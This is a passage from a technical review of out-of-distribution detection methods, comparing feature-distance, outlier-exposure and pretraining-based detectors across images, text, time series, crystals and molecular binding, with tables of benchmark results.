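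On the convolutional networks, the largest logit and the energy score most consistently performed best for near inputs. As the novel images became more distant, the best scores tended to be those based on feature geometry, including CTM, which compares a feature's direction with the class means, and fDBD, which uses its distance from the decision boundaries. This resembles CIDER's results, where distance was more useful for far inputs than for near ones. But the "near" group is less demanding than its name suggests. The six novel sets contained scenes, textures and house numbers, and OpenOOD v1.5 treats three of them as far-OOD for CIFAR networks.

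The scores that worked best for the vision transformers, by contrast, mostly measured how much of a feature lies outside the main directions of the training data. The transformers were also much less collapsed than the convolutional networks. Misalignment between the classifier weights and the class means, where 0 is perfect alignment, averaged between 0.85 and 1.27 for the transformers and between 0.03 and 0.13 for the convolutional networks.

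Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then described each network by eight measurements of neural collapse. Networks with similar measurements tended to have similar detector rankings, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.70 depending on the type of network and training. The relationship remained after they controlled for performance on the known classes, but they caution that it may not be causal.

To test its practical value, they trained a simple model on the VGG-13 results to shortlist detectors using only the eight measurements, then applied it to ResNet-18 networks. For each network, they measured regret, the difference in performance between the best detector on the shortlist and the best of all 22. Compared with always using CTM, the best single choice, the shortlist reduced average regret by 55% for near inputs, 75% for mid and 80% for far.

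These percentages overstate the method's benefit, because each shortlist contained about eight detectors and was scored by its best one, while a user would still have to choose among them. Compared with random shortlists of the same size, which is a fairer test, the reductions were about 36%, 36% and 65%. On 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned transformers, the predicted shortlists were about as good as random ones. Collapse therefore seems to influence which score works, at least among closely related convolutional networks, but the study doesn't show whether more collapse improves detection. It also didn't include networks trained with a supervised contrastive loss.

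For ImageNet, the study more directly supports Mahalanobis++, which was the best of all the scores in 34% of the comparisons. Plain Mahalanobis distance was the best in 6%.

### Training on real outliers

All the clustering losses try to leave room for novel inputs without using any. Outlier exposure, a method that Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead trains the network on images from outside the known classes and teaches it to be uncertain about them. Its loss is

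L = cross-entropy on known images + λ × average over outliers of [ −(1/C) Σ_k log p_k ]

The second term is smallest when every class has a probability of 1/C. If the network confidently labels an outlier as a dog, the other probabilities are tiny and their logarithms are large and negative, so the loss is high.

The table shows AUROC from OpenOOD v1.5. The training outliers came from 597 ImageNet classes for the CIFAR networks and from the other 800 ImageNet classes for ImageNet-200.

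| Known set | Near, softmax | Near, outlier exposure | Far, softmax | Far, outlier exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03% | 94.82% | 90.73% | 96.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27% | 88.30% | 77.76% | 81.41% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34% | 84.84% | 90.13% | 89.02% |

On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure gained 8 points on the near sets, while CIDER lost 7. No method trained without outliers came close to outlier exposure's score of 88.30%. Three other methods with access to the same outlier images scored between 77% and 81%, so how a method uses the outliers also matters.

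The network may not have learned to recognise unseen classes in general. The near group for CIFAR-100 is CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet's pictures come from ImageNet, as do the training outliers, so the network may partly have learned what ImageNet pictures look like. The average of 88.30% could hide a large difference between the two sets. For example, 99% on Tiny ImageNet and a poor 77.6% on CIFAR-10 would give the same average. Zhang and colleagues likewise attribute the high score to the similarity between the training outliers and Tiny ImageNet.

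The far sets test whether the gain extends to images unlike the training outliers. With CIFAR-10, AUROC rose by 5 points on digits, house numbers, textures and scenes, even though the outliers were pictures of ImageNet classes. But LogitNorm reached 96.74% on the same sets without any outliers. With CIFAR-100, nearest neighbours on an ordinary network beat outlier exposure on far inputs, and with ImageNet-200, outlier exposure was slightly worse than softmax confidence. Zhang and colleagues conclude that outliers help mainly when the test images resemble them.

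There is also little evidence at larger scale. Zhang and colleagues left outlier exposure out of their full ImageNet test because training outliers that don't overlap with the test classes are hard to find, and no such method had shown success on that dataset. Krumpl and colleagues cite an analysis of large benchmarks, focused on outlier exposure, in which networks that were more accurate on the known classes were worse at detecting unseen ones. They argue that the analysis covered too narrow a range of models to support a general rule.

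### Encoders that have seen much more

Pretraining a large encoder is another way for a network to learn about images outside the known classes. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the frozen features of DINOv2 and compared it with a vision transformer of the same size trained only on ImageNet. The DINOv2 classifier did better in every detection test, near and far, standard and full-spectrum. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that detection with DINOv2's features matches leading methods even without fine-tuning on the known classes.

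Training does not push such an encoder to discard features that don't help separate a thousand particular classes, which may explain its success on general photographs. The earlier tests on unseen types of tissue showed no such advantage. The fairness rules are also harder to apply, because DINOv2's training images probably include many of the animals, plants and objects that count as novel in the benchmarks. The encoder may have learned to distinguish them before the test, even though they are new to the linear classifier.

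## Evidence from text, time series and molecules

Text classifiers usually start from a pretrained encoder, as the DINOv2 classifiers do. The encoder is first trained on a large body of unlabelled text, then fine-tuned on a labelled dataset, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. Researchers can therefore compare the same encoder before and after its features form class clusters.

### Contrastive fine-tuning of text classifiers

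Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a transformer from 2019, on four known datasets in turn: two collections of film reviews, questions sorted by type, and posts from twenty newsgroups. The novel inputs came from datasets made for other tasks. To the cross-entropy they added a loss on the unnormalised features h, with two terms:

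L_pos = average of ‖h_i − h_p‖² over inputs p of the same class as i

L_neg = average of max(0, ξ − ‖h_i − h_n‖²) over inputs n of other classes

L_pos makes each class compact, and L_neg pushes classes apart until they are separated by a margin ξ, the largest squared distance between two inputs of the same class in the batch. If ξ is 9, two inputs from different classes at a squared distance of 4 add 5 to the loss, and two at a squared distance of 10 add nothing.

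The table shows FPR95, averaged over the four known datasets.

| Fine-tuning loss | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 35.0% | 7.3% |
| With supervised contrastive loss | 46.3% | 10.5% |
| With margin loss | 33.7% | 1.7% |

Most of the improvement came from switching to a distance score. The margin loss then removed most of the remaining errors, while the supervised contrastive loss made both scores worse. Normalisation doesn't explain the difference between the two losses, because the margin loss with cosine distance still reached 3.0%.

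Zhou and colleagues also ran a harder test in which the novel inputs came from a held-out class of the same dataset. With Mahalanobis distance, the margin loss raised AUROC from 75.5% to 76.6% on question types and from 77.2% to 78.5% on newsgroups, but no method reached 80%.

### Detection without fine-tuning

In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) measured distances in the features of a pre-trained RoBERTa without fine-tuning it. The table compares the model's AUROC before and after fine-tuning with cross-entropy.

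| Known and novel texts | Mahalanobis, frozen | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbours, frozen | Nearest neighbours, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newsgroup posts, logical-inference sentences | 100.0% | 94.5% | 100.0% | 92.2% |
| IMDB film reviews, SST-2 film reviews | 99.6% | 89.3% | 96.7% | 86.5% |
| News categories, unseen news categories | 55.0% | 87.7% | 81.6% | 92.5% |

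The frozen encoder detected novel text almost perfectly when it came from another dataset, but much less well when it came from unseen classes of the same dataset. The angles between features help explain the difference. In the frozen encoder, the means of the twenty newsgroup classes were only 1.5° apart on average, so the posts formed one narrow cluster, and other datasets formed their own clusters. Fine-tuning moved the class means about 91° apart. According to Uppaal and colleagues, text from other datasets then falls between the class clusters, where it is harder to detect. Fine-tuning did, however, separate unseen news categories from the known ones, which they had previously overlapped.

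DINOv2 showed the same pattern on tissue samples, which it easily distinguished from photographs but not from new types of tissue. For text, at least, training that forms class clusters seems to help detect unseen classes but hurt detection of text from unfamiliar sources. It isn't clear which loss works best for unseen classes, because the published results for unseen news categories are identical for cross-entropy and supervised contrastive fine-tuning on all eight measures, which looks like a copying error.

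Both film review datasets have the same two classes, positive and negative, so a classifier trained on one can label the other. Uppaal and colleagues count the second dataset as novel, while Zhou and colleagues explicitly do not. If the aim is to reject only new classes, the detector should accept reviews from the second dataset, so an AUROC of 99.6% for rejecting them is a bad result.

Freezing the encoder also makes the classifier less accurate. Training only a new final layer gave 61% accuracy after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after 10 epochs of full fine-tuning. Stopping fine-tuning early is one compromise, since with one method AUROC on the logical-inference sentences fell from 95.5% after one epoch to 91.9% after ten. A system could also keep the frozen encoder for detection and use a fine-tuned copy for classification, but it would then have to run both.

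More recent papers differ on whether fine-tuning helps novelty detection. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites a study of the LLaMA language models in which fine-tuning on known data could improve detection. *Trust The Typical* (2026) states that fine-tuning for a task degrades the geometry that distance-based detection needs. Both claims can be right, depending on how the novel text differs from the known text.

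### Distances in language models

A transformer computes a feature vector for every token (a word or part of one), and a detector usually averages these into a single vector. Averaging can hide what makes a text unusual. Suppose every known text has two tokens, with features at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and every novel text has two tokens, with features at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Every text then averages to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the known texts from the novel ones.

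Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, replaced the plain average with several weighted ones. For each learned vector w_j, the method weights token z_s in proportion to exp(β w_j · z_s), so the tokens best aligned with w_j count most. It then measures the difference along w_j between this weighted average and the one for the whole training corpus, and sums the squared differences over all the learned vectors. With β = 0 and as many vectors as feature dimensions, the result is equivalent to ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

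They tested it on PEGASUS, a summarisation model fine-tuned on BBC news articles. The table shows FPR95 for features of the input text.

| Detector | CNN and Daily Mail articles | Average of four novel sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis | 92.16% | 39.69% |
| Nearest neighbours | 99.39% | 60.56% |
| Deep SVDD | 74.20% | 27.84% |
| AP-OOD | 12.88% | 4.67% |

The frozen model had therefore kept information about the source that averaging removed. The gain was much smaller for an English–French translation model, where average FPR95 was 75.25%, compared with 80.27% for nearest neighbours. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) also keeps tokens separate. It computes a Mahalanobis distance at each token position in a robot-control model and uses the largest distance to detect unfamiliar situations.

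Distance can rank inputs the wrong way round. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) reports this for Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Saghir described each text by nine numbers, most of which summarise how the model's internal features change from layer to layer, and measured the text's Mahalanobis distance from a reference set of 200 to 250 normal texts. With hate speech as the novel class, AUROC was 44.4%, worse than chance. A linear classifier trained on the same nine numbers, using labelled examples of both groups, reached 64.4%.

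The explanation is that a group's average squared distance from the reference mean has two parts:

average squared distance = squared distance of the group's centre + spread around that centre

For example, suppose known inputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, while novel ones have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The average squared distance from 0 is 4 for known inputs and 1.25 for novel ones. If both groups are normally distributed, AUROC is about 38%.

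The hate speech had this geometry, with a centre farther from the reference than that of normal texts but a smaller spread. When Saghir expanded the hate-speech features until the two spreads matched, AUROC rose to 54.5%. Matching the spreads for spam, which was more spread out than normal texts, lowered AUROC from 74.2% to 63.6%. In ten other evaluations, distance did better than chance in five and the rest were inconclusive, so such reversals are not the rule.

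Training for compactness is meant to prevent this problem, but "normal text" may be too varied to form a tight cluster. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) avoids this difficulty when detecting machine-written text by treating machine-written text as known and human writing, which varies more, as novel.

Text length can also inflate results. Another detector that Saghir tested had an AUROC of 91.9% on spam, but this fell to 53.0% when the spam and normal messages had similar lengths.

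### What "novel" means after broad pretraining

An input can be new to a task but similar to the encoder's pretraining data. RoBERTa was very probably pretrained on text like the logical-inference sentences, even though they are new to the task of sorting newsgroup posts. Saghir and Uppaal et al. both define novelty relative to the task's data, not the pretraining data. Their results therefore show how well an encoder separates kinds of text it may have been pretrained on, but provide little evidence about text unlike anything in its training.

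Earlier exposure may even be why detection works. With Mahalanobis distance and ordinary fine-tuning, Zhou and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 13.3% for BERT and 7.3% for RoBERTa, which was trained on more text. The two models also differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive.

Testing for the other kind of novelty would require inputs known to be absent from pretraining. Hofmann and colleagues point out that such inputs are hard to find because the training data are very broad and developers often keep them private. Large language models also train in several phases, so it isn't obvious which phase defines "known". Hofmann and colleagues tried their method on a small language model, Pythia-160M, but left large ones to future work.

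Which kind of novelty matters depends on the application. A bank may want its assistant to refuse questions about cooking, even if its pretraining data included many recipes. Familiarity from pretraining also doesn't guarantee good output. Hofmann and colleagues cite a summarisation model fine-tuned on BBC articles that often produced "All images are copyrighted" when given CNN articles, although news articles were not new to the pretrained model.

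One detector in the survey makes this distinction explicit by comparing the probabilities that a language model assigns to a text before and after fine-tuning:

S(x) = log p_after(x) − log p_before(x)

Fine-tuning makes text like the known data more probable, so a high ratio of the fine-tuned model's probability to the original model's suggests a known input. The ratio cancels what the two models have in common, as subtraction does in relative Mahalanobis distance. *Trust The Typical* objects that the method assumes the original model covers all the anomalies. If both models give an unfamiliar text a low probability, the ratio may not reveal it.

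### Time series on a sphere

Networks trained only on the known data avoid this ambiguity. Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026), in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained such networks on recordings from motion sensors, heart monitors and other instruments. Their method, HyperTF, has one encoder for the signal itself and another for its frequencies, which it obtains with a Fourier transform. If z_t and z_f are the two normalised features, the basic loss is

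L = CE(z_t) + CE(z_f) + (1 − z_t · z_f)

CE is the normalised softmax loss, with a scale of 40 and trainable prototypes that both encoders share. The last term pulls the two features of each recording together.

Lunardi and colleagues used 158 datasets from two archives, UCR (one signal per recording) and UEA (several signals per recording). They treated each dataset in turn as known and the others as novel. The table shows AUROC for near-OOD inputs, which come from other datasets of the same type, such as a second collection of heart recordings.

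| Method | UCR | UEA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 54.45% | 55.19% |
| Mahalanobis, cross-entropy network | 91.90% | 87.56% |
| Centre loss | 92.73% | 89.17% |
| CIDER | 92.78% | 92.74% |
| SSD+ with Mahalanobis++ | 93.83% | 93.44% |
| HyperTF | 93.94% | 97.76% |

HyperTF gained more than 4 points over the next-best method on UEA but almost nothing on UCR. Lunardi and colleagues also added the components one at a time on UEA, showing which ones produced the gain.

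| Training | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis++ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 85.80% | 93.49% |
| Normalised softmax | 92.86% | 94.58% |
| With two random crops and an input layer | 95.69% | 97.63% |
| With an added compactness loss | 95.51% | 97.55% |
| With an added separation loss | 93.78% | 97.28% |
| With frequencies and the consistency term | 95.92% | 97.47% |

Moving to the sphere raised AUROC by 7 points with nearest neighbours but by only 1 with Mahalanobis++, which already did well on the ordinary network. The input layer, which transforms each time step before the encoder and is unrelated to clustering, added nearly 3 more points. The compactness and separation losses didn't improve near-OOD AUROC, perhaps because the normalised softmax already encourages both properties. The frequency encoder also barely changed near-OOD AUROC, although with nearest neighbours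 it helped cut FPR95 from 10.15% to 7.94%.

Two heart-recording datasets can differ in equipment and preprocessing as well as in their classes. Lunardi and colleagues used separate datasets because changes of equipment are common in practice, but this design doesn't show whether a detector would detect a new kind of heartbeat recorded on the same equipment. Hofmann and colleagues came closer to testing this in an experiment on sound. They trained a transformer to recognise 7 kinds of industrial machine by their noise and tested it on 8 other kinds from the same collection. FPR95 was 22.35% with their method and 36.43% with softmax confidence.

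### Networks that predict numbers

A regression network predicts a quantity instead of a class, so it has no class clusters for a detector to use. If its last layer computes w · z + b from the feature z, training only has to place z at the right position along w. A network that predicts stiffness may then give an unfamiliar crystal the same feature as a known crystal that is equally stiff.

*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 detectors on graph neural networks, which represent a crystal as atoms joined by links. Four architectures were trained to predict five properties, with groups of materials, such as oxides or cubic crystals, withheld as the novel inputs. Averaged over 264 combinations of property, architecture and withheld group, the best detector, cosine similarity to the nearest training feature, had an AUROC of 53.1%. The feature norm scored 50.0%. The paper treated features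 with small norms as familiar, the opposite of the usual convention for images, but reversing the rule would also give 50.0%.

They also trained linear classifiers on labelled known and novel features, much like Li and colleagues' oracles. The table shows the average AUROC for each property.

| Predicted property | Cosine similarity | Labelled linear classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refractive index | 56.9% | 59.9% |
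| Shear modulus | 56.0% | 60.0% |
| Bulk modulus | 50.5% | 49.4% |
| Formation energy | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Phonon frequency | 50.6% | 49.9% |

For refractive index and shear modulus, the features contain some information about novelty that the detectors miss, so premise 3 fails. For the other properties, even the labelled classifier detects no novelty, which suggests that the novel features lie among the known ones and premise 2 fails. Yu and colleagues suggest that a network can predict bulk modulus from coarse quantities, such as density and average bond stiffness, and discard the details of composition.

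That explanation is less convincing for formation energy, which depends heavily on which elements a crystal contains, so it is odd that a classifier can't recover even the presence of oxygen from such a network. The result needs an independent check before anyone treats it as a general fact about regression.

In 111 of the 264 combinations, the networks' prediction error was no larger on novel crystals than on known ones, so rejecting the novel crystals would have brought little benefit. In the other combinations, the AUROC for cosine similarity was about 18 points higher for each doubling of the error. Yu and colleagues did not test networks trained to form clusters, so the benchmark does not show whether such training would help.

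Distance scores did much better in another study of a regression network. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs*, Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues (2025) used a network that predicts how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein, and withheld seven protein families from its training. They compared five standard detectors applied to the network's features, including Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours, with a diffusion model, which learns to turn molecular structures into noise and back. With the diffusion model, they measured how directly each structure moved towards noise. The table shows AUROC.

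| Withheld protein family | Binding network's features | Diffusion paths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kinases | 80.4% | 84.2% |
| Oestrogen receptors | 72.1% | 75.4% |
| HIV proteases | 92.2% | 96.3% |
| Carbonic anhydrases | 72.8% | 95.1% |
| Urokinase | 92.8% | 88.8% |
| HSP82 chaperones | 65.9% | 93.9% |
| Transporters | 91.9% | 63.9% |

Features without class clusters can therefore still be used to detect novelty, perhaps because a new protein family is a larger change than a new crystal symmetry. But the figures in both columns are optimistic. Those for the binding network use the best of the five detectors for each family, and choosing the best one requires labelled novel examples. The diffusion detector's decision rule was fitted using novel examples. Graber and colleagues also took the known complexes for these comparisons from the training data, and either model would probably score these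 as more familiar than new complexes from known families.
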